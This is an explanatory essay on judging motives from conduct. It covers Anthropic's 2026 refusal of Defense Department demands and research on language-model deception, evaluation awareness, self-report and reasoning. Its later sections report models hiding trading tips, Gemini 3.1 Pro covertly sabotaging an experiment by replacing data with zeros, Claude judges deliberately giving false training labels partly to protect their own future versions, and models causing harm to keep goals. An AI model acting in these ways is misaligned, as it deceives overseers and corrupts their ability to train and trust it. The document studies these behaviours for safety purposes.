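The average of n people's predictions correlates with the truth at about r√n/√(1 + (n − 1)c), where r is the correlation of one person's predictions with the truth and c is the correlation between two people's predictions. If the women had agreed only because each knew a little of the truth, c would have been r², or about 0.03, and the average would have correlated with the truth at about 0.70. The actual correlation was 0.42, which implies that c was about 0.15. The women seem to have shared mistaken beliefs as well as true ones, perhaps because some women had an undeserved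 reputation for generosity or meanness. With c at 0.15, even an unlimited number of predictions would raise the correlation only to about 0.46.

Employees share more sources of information than sorority sisters do. They hear the same speeches, read the same internal messages and discuss the same rumours at lunch. Suppose 90 in 100 employees would call sincere leaders sincere, and 60 in 100 would say the same of insincere leaders. One favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five independent favourable reports have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and would raise the probability that the leaders are sincere from 0.30 to about 0.76. But if all five employees formed their opinion from one moving speech, their reports together have a ratio of only 1.5 and raise the probability to about 0.39.

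People's judgments can stop being independent just because they learn what others think. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers before revising their own. The answers became more alike but not more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. An observer should therefore question employees separately and, if possible, use what they wrote before a controversy started and they learned what their colleagues thought.

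She should also look for witnesses whose biases differ. If a current employee with shares and a former employee with a grievance both say that the board turned down a profitable contract for safety reasons, a shared interest can't explain their agreement. The former employee's report is especially valuable because, given his grievance, he would have preferred to say something else. Criticism from someone who will lose money by it is also usually stronger evidence than praise from the same person. Suppose that employees with shares publicly criticise selfish leaders ten times in 100 and moral leaders twice, and that they praise moral leaders 80 times in 100 and selfish ones 70 times. Their criticism then has a likelihood ratio of five against the leaders, while their praise has a ratio of only about 1.1 in the leaders' favour.

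Witnesses with different biases can still share a source. The former employee may have learned about the contract from the same announcement as the current one, so he may add little about why the board turned it down. The observer should ask both how they know. Someone who sat in the meeting can report whether the directors discussed the safety risk before or after they learned that a journalist had asked about the contract, and whether anyone proposed accepting the contract if the journalist lost interest.

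## A contested case: an AI company refuses a military demand

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Some people saw the refusal as an act of conscience, while others saw it as a way to win customers. The evidence is unusually good because the dispute went to court and the government had to submit its emails with the company.

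### How the dispute unfolded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts, many of them from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always banned the two purposes, but by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

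Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about the bans by email with Emil Michael, a senior defence official, from December onwards. On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without them. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, the department's affiliates or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

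The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department also reached a deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

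That second designation still stands. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The department said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). In September it was preparing to move the rest of its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But Anthropic still supplies other parts of the government. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that vetted public-sector security teams can now use one of Anthropic's most capable models to find software flaws.

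### Three readings of the refusal

The simplest argument that Anthropic acted on principle is that it could have signed. It would have kept its contract and avoided the designation, and it could have told its critics that the law already limits what the military may do. It refused after hearing what the punishment would be. The reasons Amodei gave the department in private also matched the ones he gave in public. He thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, and that AI could assemble legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law did not anticipate.

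Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in The Guardian that the refusal was a strategic decision. It let Anthropic present itself as "the moral and trustworthy AI provider", a phrase that the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t bet that the Pentagon* quotes from their article. They expect companies to "posture to gain consumer and buyer confidence" and don't find it shameful, but they warn against mistaking it for service to the public. Their reading is plausible partly because of what Anthropic sells. A business that gives Claude its confidential files can't check how Anthropic will treat them, so it has reason to pay more for a supplier with a reputation for keeping to its limits. Anthropic also competes for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about how people use their work.

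On the third reading, the company wanted both to prevent the two uses and to gain by refusing them. This is probably the most common view of companies in general, but it leaves open whether Anthropic would have refused if it had expected no goodwill in return.

Much of what Anthropic did doesn't help answer this. A company with a strong enough conscience would probably have done everything in the table below, but so would one that refused only because it expected to gain.

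| What Anthropic did | Why a company acting for gain might do the same |
|---|---|
| Had the two bans in its terms from the start | They cost nothing until the department objected |
| Accepted other military work, including offensive cyber operations | The work paid |
| Offered to help the department change supplier | The offer was cheap and made the company look reasonable |
| Said that it was acting from conscience | Any company in its position would say so |
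| Cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars by its own account | This pleased Washington and hindered foreign competitors |
| Kept to its refusal after February | Backing down in public would have been humiliating |

The first row rules out one cynical explanation, that Anthropic invented the bans to start a fight. The second row shows that any principle behind the refusal was narrow. Amodei wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that even fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to this, so he wasn't objecting to war itself.

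Self-interest also explains one of his two objections better than the other. A company has a commercial reason to keep an unreliable product out of weapons, because it will share the blame if a weapon kills the wrong people. It has less to fear from surveillance, which is secret and, as Amodei complained, often legal. The surveillance ban is therefore somewhat better evidence of a moral motive than the weapons ban.

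### What the company expected in February

As with the builder's gift to the village school, the refusal's value as evidence of moral motives depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose and gain by it, which may be very different from what they actually lost and gained.

The agreement was a small part of the company's business. The company put government contracts at less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue in the prospectus for its public share offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The prospectus dates from months after the department started removing Claude, so the percentage may have been higher in February.

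Hegseth's threat was more serious, because companies that work for the department also buy Claude for other purposes. In March, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had reason to choose high figures because it was asking for emergency relief. The judges called the financial risk "relatively contained", while the California court later said the government's measures threatened to cripple the company.

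The leaders may not have believed that Hegseth would do it, or that he could. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued after the announcement, said that the law didn't allow Hegseth to interfere with contractors' other business. If the leaders already believed this on 26 February, they may have expected the courts to limit the damage. But they would have had reason to say it to reassure customers, whether or not they believed it.

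Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the leaders saw a one in five chance of losing $2 billion in business. The expected loss would be $400 million, or $600 million if they also counted the full value of the agreement. In October, Reuters (relayed by Mint) reported that the share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Even if the company was worth only a tenth of that in February, $600 million would be 0.3 per cent of its value. A company with no conscience might pay that for a modest increase in its customers' trust. It would be much less likely to accept a 50 per cent chance of losing every customer that works for the American military.

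The gains that people mention most came after the decision. The Decoder reports that Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's App Store, and TechRadar reports that many users deleted OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic's leaders could not have known this would happen, though they could have expected some public approval. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed the subject with the New York Times two weeks before the refusal. An observer can read these statements as preparing an audience or as saying what he thought. Either way, they made signing in February less attractive, because he would have had to abandon demands he had published the month before.

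It still isn't clear that the refusal has benefited Anthropic. The company warns in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies list even unlikely risks there to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that customers are leaving.

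Some investors were unhappy with how Amodei handled the negotiations, and one person briefed on the matter told Reuters that it was "an ego and diplomacy problem". We would expect investors to be pleased if the refusal had been an obvious commercial success, so their complaint is weak evidence against profit as the motive. But it also suggests another self-interested motive, that Amodei was too proud to be seen giving in.

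### Rejecting a compromise

Instead of refusing, a company that wanted only the reputation could have accepted a loosely worded ban, announced that it had protected the public, and let the department do as it liked. On 26 February Amodei said that the department's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune (2026). In a memo to staff soon afterwards, he accused OpenAI of accepting such a compromise. He called its approach "safety theater" and said that it was more concerned with "placating employees" than with preventing abuse, according to Fortune (2026).

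If Anthropic's leaders thought that a vague ban would satisfy the public, their refusal to accept one is evidence that they cared about the uses themselves. But they may have expected it to fool nobody, and then a company concerned only with its image would have refused too. TechRadar's account of users' reactions to the OpenAI deal suggests that this expectation would have been reasonable.

Amodei also judges OpenAI's deal as a competitor. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those clauses are as strong as they sound, OpenAI negotiated much of what Anthropic lost its contract over. Anthropic's concern could still have been sincere, but poor bargaining would then also partly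 explain its refusal. To judge how strong the clauses are, an observer would need the full wording of the contracts and some knowledge of how the department interprets them.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The company had earlier pledged to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

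This counts against the claim that Anthropic keeps its moral commitments regardless of the consequences. By pausing, it could lose its place among the leading developers, which is worth far more than one agreement with the Defense Department. Like the shopkeeper who resists the temptation of one coin but not of a thousand, Anthropic may have had a motive strong enough to make it refuse the demand but too weak to make it pause.

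There is also a moral argument for dropping the pledge. If one careful company stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. On this view, Anthropic kept its aim and changed only its opinion of how to achieve it. We would then expect it to favour a slowdown that also bound its competitors, and in September Amodei did call for an industry-wide slowdown. But a selfish company near the front of the race might want the same thing, since it would keep its position while spending less to defend it.

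The change is hard to explain on the positioning reading too, because a company that sells itself as the moral supplier damages its product when it withdraws its best-known promise. Dropping the pledge is easiest to explain if Anthropic's leaders cared about both safety and staying at the frontier, and gave way on safety when it threatened their place at the frontier.

### What insiders, critics and judges add

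The memo about OpenAI is the closest thing to a private statement of Amodei's views. He often writes at length to employees, and Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only one other such message that had reached the press. Amodei therefore had some reason to expect privacy, and he was still angry about the wording of the limits, which is slightly more likely if the limits mattered to him. But he was writing to employees whose loyalty he needed, hours after a rival had taken his customer. He apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said that it did not reflect his considered views.

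Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the 24 February meeting to the court, and the government didn't dispute her account. She said Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Her account is good evidence of what people said, but not of whether Anthropic would still have refused if it had expected no credit for doing so.

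Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September, warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested, so he presumably gave up money. That makes his warning more credible, but it is about the technology and is little evidence of why Anthropic refused the department seven months earlier.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, although their employers compete with it. Their support is evidence that people in the industry thought the refusal was right, or that the government's response was wrong, but the employees weren't in a position to know why Anthropic refused.

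The government's main accusation of bad faith concerns the American military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that he doubted Anthropic would keep its software running because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one against Maduro. Amodei's February statement says that Anthropic "never raised objections to particular military operations", and the company suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

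Asking a question isn't the same as objecting, so both accounts could be true. If the executive did object, Amodei's statement was wrong, and we should trust the company's other statements less. But the objection would also be evidence that somebody at Anthropic cared how the military used Claude, because a private complaint to a contractor wins no customers or public credit.

The D.C. Circuit made no finding about Anthropic's motives when it wrote that it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The judges held that the law depends on what the company does, "not why Anthropic does it", so they could accept that its intentions were good without examining them.

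The California judge had to decide why the government had acted. The department said it feared Anthropic might sabotage its own model. But days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and immediately afterward the department kept negotiating with it. The court concluded that officials who feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the designation under the other law, was satisfied that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

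### Combining the evidence

Three pieces of evidence might change an observer's mind about whether Anthropic would have refused even if it had expected no goodwill: the refusal under threat, the rejection of a vaguer ban, and the dropped pledge. The table below gives invented likelihood ratios that two reasonable people might assign to them. Both people start with a probability of 0.50 that Anthropic would have refused anyway, and a ratio above one raises that probability.

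| Evidence | Ratio if the leaders feared the threat and could have accepted a vague ban | Ratio if they expected the threat to fail and a vague ban to fool nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing after Hegseth's ultimatum | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Rejecting vaguer limits | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All three together | 2.63 | 0.55 |
| New probability | 0.72 | 0.35 |

They saw the same events but reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagree about what a few people at Anthropic believed in the last week of February. They also disagree about the pledge, which the first thinks partly reflects a change of mind about what works. Multiplying the ratios probably exaggerates the difference, because refusing the ultimatum and rejecting the vaguer limits were parts of one decision.

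Documents from before the refusal could help settle the disagreement. The second person's assumptions would seem more plausible if the board's papers forecast an increase in sales, and the first person's would if the directors refused despite a forecast of serious loss.

### OpenAI's shelved release

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 raises the same difficulty. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. By waiting, OpenAI gave up revenue and may have let competitors get ahead.

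A company would do this whether it wanted to protect the public or itself. AI agents, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, had hacked into other organisations' systems that year, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. If 90 in 100 companies with a moral motive would have shelved the model, and 75 in 100 without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

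Anthropic's refusal may be stronger evidence than OpenAI's decision to hold back its model, because the government had threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing, whereas OpenAI could expect regulators and customers to approve. But this difference matters only if Anthropic's leaders took the threat seriously. OpenAI's decision would be stronger evidence if the company kept holding the model back after public attention had moved on and a competitor had released something similar. If OpenAI instead released it at that point without fixing the fault, that would suggest it had been worried mainly about the attention.

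## Language models: conduct, self-report and partial inspection

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a vast collection of writing, then on example answers and ratings that reflect what the developer wants. Many models now also work as agents, running programs, sending emails and editing files to complete a task. When such an agent refuses to help with a fraud, the refusal alone does not show whether it acted from a moral motive, just as the shopkeeper's correct change does not show whether he did.

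### What a motive could be in a language model

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can have motives. On some views, wanting something requires consciousness or a particular kind of internal structure, and nobody has shown that models have either. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they would like to discuss with what they chose to read in a virtual building. The two often matched, but Tagliabue and Dung accept that this is not strong evidence of preferences in the more demanding senses.

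Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, use a less demanding sense of motivation. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. When the models later had to choose between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both its rating and the quality of its work. The researchers conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about inner experience.

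To judge a model's motives from outside, we only need to ask which goal, if changed, would change what the model does. Suppose an agent refuses to send a false invoice. If its goal is to save the company from a fine, it should send the invoice once it learns that no fine is possible, whereas it should still refuse if its goal is to protect the customer. A model has no use for money, but it could in this sense pursue other advantages for itself, such as a passing score or avoiding replacement. This test doesn't settle whether a model, or a company, could deserve praise for its motives.

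### One output, several explanations

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This announcement looks like a plan to deceive even though the second toss doesn't depend on the first or on what anyone will believe.

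A language model's answers also depend partly on chance. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than a certain number of warnings. In the cases where the software could pick the false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the truth a higher probability. A single false statement therefore doesn't show that the model gave it a higher probability than the truth.

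A model that favours a false answer may simply be mistaken. To test whether the chance of misleading someone affected the answer, Shkolnikov had the models play a trading system that had used a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received the tip. In some versions she already knew about it, so a lie could not mislead her. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance of misleading her influenced the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, and for Qwen it almost disappeared under one wording.

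Shkolnikov then tested whether the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions. Telling the trading system to maximise its returns made both models more inclined to hide the tip. If they hid it to increase returns, the instruction should have made them less inclined to do so when hiding it would lose money. Instead, it still increased concealment, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. This result does not fit the obvious explanation that the models lied to make money. Shkolnikov treats it as exploratory, because further checks suggested that the models had not reliably taken in which answer would make money.

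The last experiment tested where the strategy came from. Some versions of the instructions gave the system a reason to hide the tip, and others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this strategy increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a reason to deceive was not enough to produce the same behaviour. Any deception that remained without the strategy could still have come from the models' training data, which includes many stories about people who lie for profit.

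Shkolnikov calls this an identification problem. The same output could come from the model's own goal, a goal supplied by the prompt, or a pattern learned in training. He argues that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive goal to be the model's own.

The standard may be too strict if it excludes every goal that came from training. Parents can care about their children for the children's sake even though natural selection made them loving, so a goal's origin doesn't settle whether an agent wants it for its own sake. In practice, though, a goal from training differs from one in the prompt, because it goes with the model into every conversation, while the next user can replace a goal in the prompt. An observer who wants to predict what the model will do elsewhere therefore has good reason to separate the two sources, even if she doubts that a model could have goals with no outside source.

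Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that deceptive behaviour may have no goal behind it. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical could help us tell which. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting to the name, not trying to mislead her.

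Many experiments also have the model play a character, as Shkolnikov's did. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that lies in such a role is trying to deceive anyone or following an instruction to write fiction. The same doubt applies to good conduct, since a model playing an honest accountant may be honest only while the role requires it.

### Tests that the model may recognise

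A developer can test a model in thousands of invented situations before releasing it, but the model may detect that they are invented. This evaluation awareness weakens good conduct as evidence, just as the builder's suspicion of an inspector did.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in tests, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. We would expect this result if recognising a test improves behaviour. But it doesn't prove that believing it was in a test made Claude behave better, because something else about those runs may have affected both what Claude wrote and what it did.

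In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) counted how often newer models voiced suspicions that they were being tested. In one invented situation, an AI company asks the model to run an experiment that the model has objected to on moral grounds. The experiment would remove another model's ability to describe its own inner states. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In 12 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five. Models from other companies each did so in two runs at most.

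These counts include only suspicions that a model put into words. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so a count of zero doesn't make good conduct fully trustworthy. The samples are also small. Ten of the models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but a model that did so one time in ten would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage.

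Recognising a test can also make bad conduct harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, sometimes by replacing the data it needed with zeros. The sabotage occurred in seven of the 12 runs where the model had voiced suspicion and four of the eight where it had not. The difference is too small to mean much, but suspicion did not appear to make the model behave better. A model that treats the situation as a story might sabotage the experiment because sabotage is what usually happens in such stories.

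### Changing what the model stands to achieve

Lynch and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on motives. They asked models to act as judges in a system that trains other models. Each judge read conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with mass surveillance or with causing distress to AI systems. The judge had to label each conversation "compliant" if Claude had followed its instructions and "non-compliant" if it had not, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

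The experimenters varied one sentence about how the developer would use the label. In the standard version, the developer would use conversations labelled "non-compliant" as bad examples, to teach future models not to refuse in this way. In the reversed version, it would use those labelled "compliant" instead. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time in the standard version and 3.3 per cent in the reversed one. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6 and 16.7 per cent.

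The conversations and the correct label were the same in both versions, so neither confusion about the task nor ordinary carelessness explains the difference. In the modest sense, protecting the habit of refusal was a motive for the wrong labels. The low error rate in the reversed version doesn't show that the judges were honest there. The correct label also protected refusals in that version, so a judge that cared only about protecting them would have given it too, much as the shrewd shopkeeper gives correct change while honesty is good for business.

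Lynch and colleagues then gave the judges an explicit option to decline. The Claude judges declined in most cases, but in the standard version Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time. These errors are hard to attribute to a forced choice. Stricter instructions about what counted as compliance reduced the errors a good deal, to between 6.7 and 23.3 per cent for the Claude judges.

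The judges may have had a moral motive for giving a false label. In some of their written reasoning, they objected to teaching AI systems to help with surveillance. Opus 4.8 sometimes objected instead that the label would change future versions of itself. A test could separate these motives by using the label to train another company's model, which would threaten the victims of surveillance just as much but leave Claude unchanged. The judges were told only that the label would train a Claude model, so this experiment doesn't separate them. The conversations were also chosen because they involved things Claude models tend to treat as important. Other companies' models made far fewer errors here, from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent, but might make more in conversations on other subjects.

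Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 choices between giving up a goal and doing something harmful to keep it, varying both the goal and the harm. They had separately asked the model which goals it would be worse to lose and which harms were more severe. Together, these two rankings explained a little over half of the variation in its choices. The model was more willing to cause harm for a goal it ranked as important and less willing when it ranked the harm as severe, as we would expect if it were weighing one against the other.

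The form of the answer also made a large difference. The model chose harm 48 per cent of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 74 per cent of the time when it had to select an action by issuing a command, although the goal and the victim were the same. An observer who inferred the strength of a motive from either figure alone would also be measuring the effect of the format.

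Jaipersaud and Creager also show that a low rate of harm need not come from restraint. They put the model in charge of a mailbox and made it find more of the facts itself.

| What the model had to do | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Decide, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45% |
| Work out which action would save the goal | 25% |
| Find the relevant messages as well | 3% |

In the last version, the model neither caused the harm nor refused to in 84 per cent of runs. It refused in only about 13 per cent. Reporting only the 3 per cent of runs in which it caused the harm would make the model look scrupulous, when usually it had not reached a decision. A more capable model might find the messages and reach one.

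### Asking a model about itself

A model can describe its values at length and will usually say that it would refuse to do harm. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined how reliable such statements are by asking models to predict their own conduct on nine tests, which covered bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and other behaviour. They tested nine models from six developers. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other three were advanced models, each run both with and without writing out its reasoning first, which made 12 entries in all.

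In one test, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models abandoned correct answers in various academic subjects after the user objected. They then correlated each model's rates with its own predictions to see whether it could predict where it was most likely to do this. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, although it did so more often in some than in others.

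| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the models were given only a description, their statements about themselves were almost useless. Giving them the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself still gave no advantage over asking it to predict what capable AI agents in general would do. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance.

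Other comparisons had similar results. When models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' self-reports predicted a given model's conduct better (a correlation of 0.35) than its own self-report did. Blandfort and Pawar also showed each model a record of its past conduct, which produced a correlation of 0.19, while a different model that read the same record reached 0.28. So the useful information was in the record, and the model whose conduct it described was no better at interpreting it.

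On tests of whether an agent follows company policy, the models differed so much that almost none of the measurable variation was common to them all, so each had distinctive conduct to predict. The more advanced models did not predict their own conduct detectably better than the others did. Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions made from the exact questions contained a little information that other models' conduct did not, but they cannot say whether it came from self-knowledge or from reading the questions well.

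Asking models about themselves did make their answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they had the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On a test of ability, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. People err in the same direction, as the students at the flower sale did, and the remedy is similar. Asking the model what AI agents generally do will produce an equally accurate and less flattering answer.

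The study is limited as evidence about motives because Blandfort and Pawar asked models only how often they would do something, and a person can know why she did something without knowing how often she would do it. The researchers also could not fully tell whether a model was ignorant of its conduct or hiding it. Either would be a reason not to be reassured when a model says "I would refuse."

### Models that describe themselves as harmful

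Some models describe themselves differently when their conduct changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) gave three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training (fine-tuning) on either wrong answers to trivia questions or code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly in general, for instance by insulting people or giving dangerous advice. Vaugrante and colleagues then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage.

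At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of each model's answers and asked the model in several ways whether it was good or evil, honest or dishonest, harmless or harmful. Both scores ran from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 before the extra training.

| Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Model's rating of itself |
|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
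| After training on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, the correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it. Nobody had trained these models on descriptions of themselves, so the change in self-rating is better evidence than a statement the developer had trained them to make.

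There may be a simpler explanation for the trivia models, which had learned to give wrong answers. For a model that starts out harmless, "evil" is a wrong answer. This explanation is less convincing for the models trained on insecure code, whose ratings also rose. But a model that answers most questions like a villain will probably answer questions about itself the same way, whether or not it has any access to its own tendencies.

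The result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. Vaugrante and colleagues found that self-ratings follow a large, general change in conduct, while Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's self-reports don't identify the situations in which it is more likely to misbehave. A developer might therefore learn from a model's answers that its conduct has become much worse in general, but not what it will do in a particular case.

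In the trivia results, retraining brought the models' self-ratings most of the way back to where they began, but their answers were still about six times as harmful as at the start. This gap was mainly in the two smaller models. Someone who relied on those models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

Findings about introspection in language models, like those about people, depend on what researchers ask the subject to report. Blandfort and Pawar discuss work by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own answers to single questions and took the results as evidence of privileged access. They also cite a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who reported some introspection about activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, and found more of it in more capable models.

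Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might do this and still fail their tests. Whatever produces a single answer is present inside the model as it answers, so training might teach the model to report on it. But how often the model lies across hundreds of situations isn't present inside it at any one moment. When they trained four models on records of the models' own conduct, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the models had partly learned to describe how they behaved before it.

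### Training a model to sound good

Developers train language models by rewarding answers that people approve of, and people approve of an assistant that says it is honest and cares about others. A model can therefore learn to say so however it would behave. Suppose that without such training, 80 in 100 well-motivated models and 50 in 100 badly motivated ones would say that they would never deceive a user, giving the statement a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of a good motive. If training raises these figures to 99 and 98, the ratio falls to about 1.01. The statement now barely helps an observer tell the two groups apart, for much the same reason that a non-disparagement agreement makes a former employee's silence uninformative.

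Such training may also improve the model. If learning to explain why deception is wrong makes it less likely to deceive, an observer should start with a higher estimate of its motives. But that estimate has to rest on evidence that the training changes conduct, because the observer learns almost nothing from hearing the model repeat what it was taught.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can sometimes use this text to distinguish between explanations that fit the same conduct. Before it sabotaged the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team and that the key was "to intervene subtly". An engineer who found only the file of zeros might have thought it was a mistake.

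But the written reasoning may not be what produced the action. In one experiment, Shkolnikov instructed a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only that it was done. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When asked later what it had chosen, the model named different options in different runs, and its subsequent explanations fitted whichever option it had named. Like the people who explained answers they had never given, the model could give a reason for a choice after the fact.

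This is a stronger objection to explanations that follow an action than to reasoning that comes before it. Text that a model has already written can influence what it writes next, so a plan may well help to cause what follows, though it may not mention everything that mattered. When Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about how the label would be used, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8 per cent of the time. In the cases they inspected, the judges never gave the use of the label as their reason, and usually argued that refusing complied with some higher rule. That argument may have been their real reason or an excuse for a conclusion that something else had produced.

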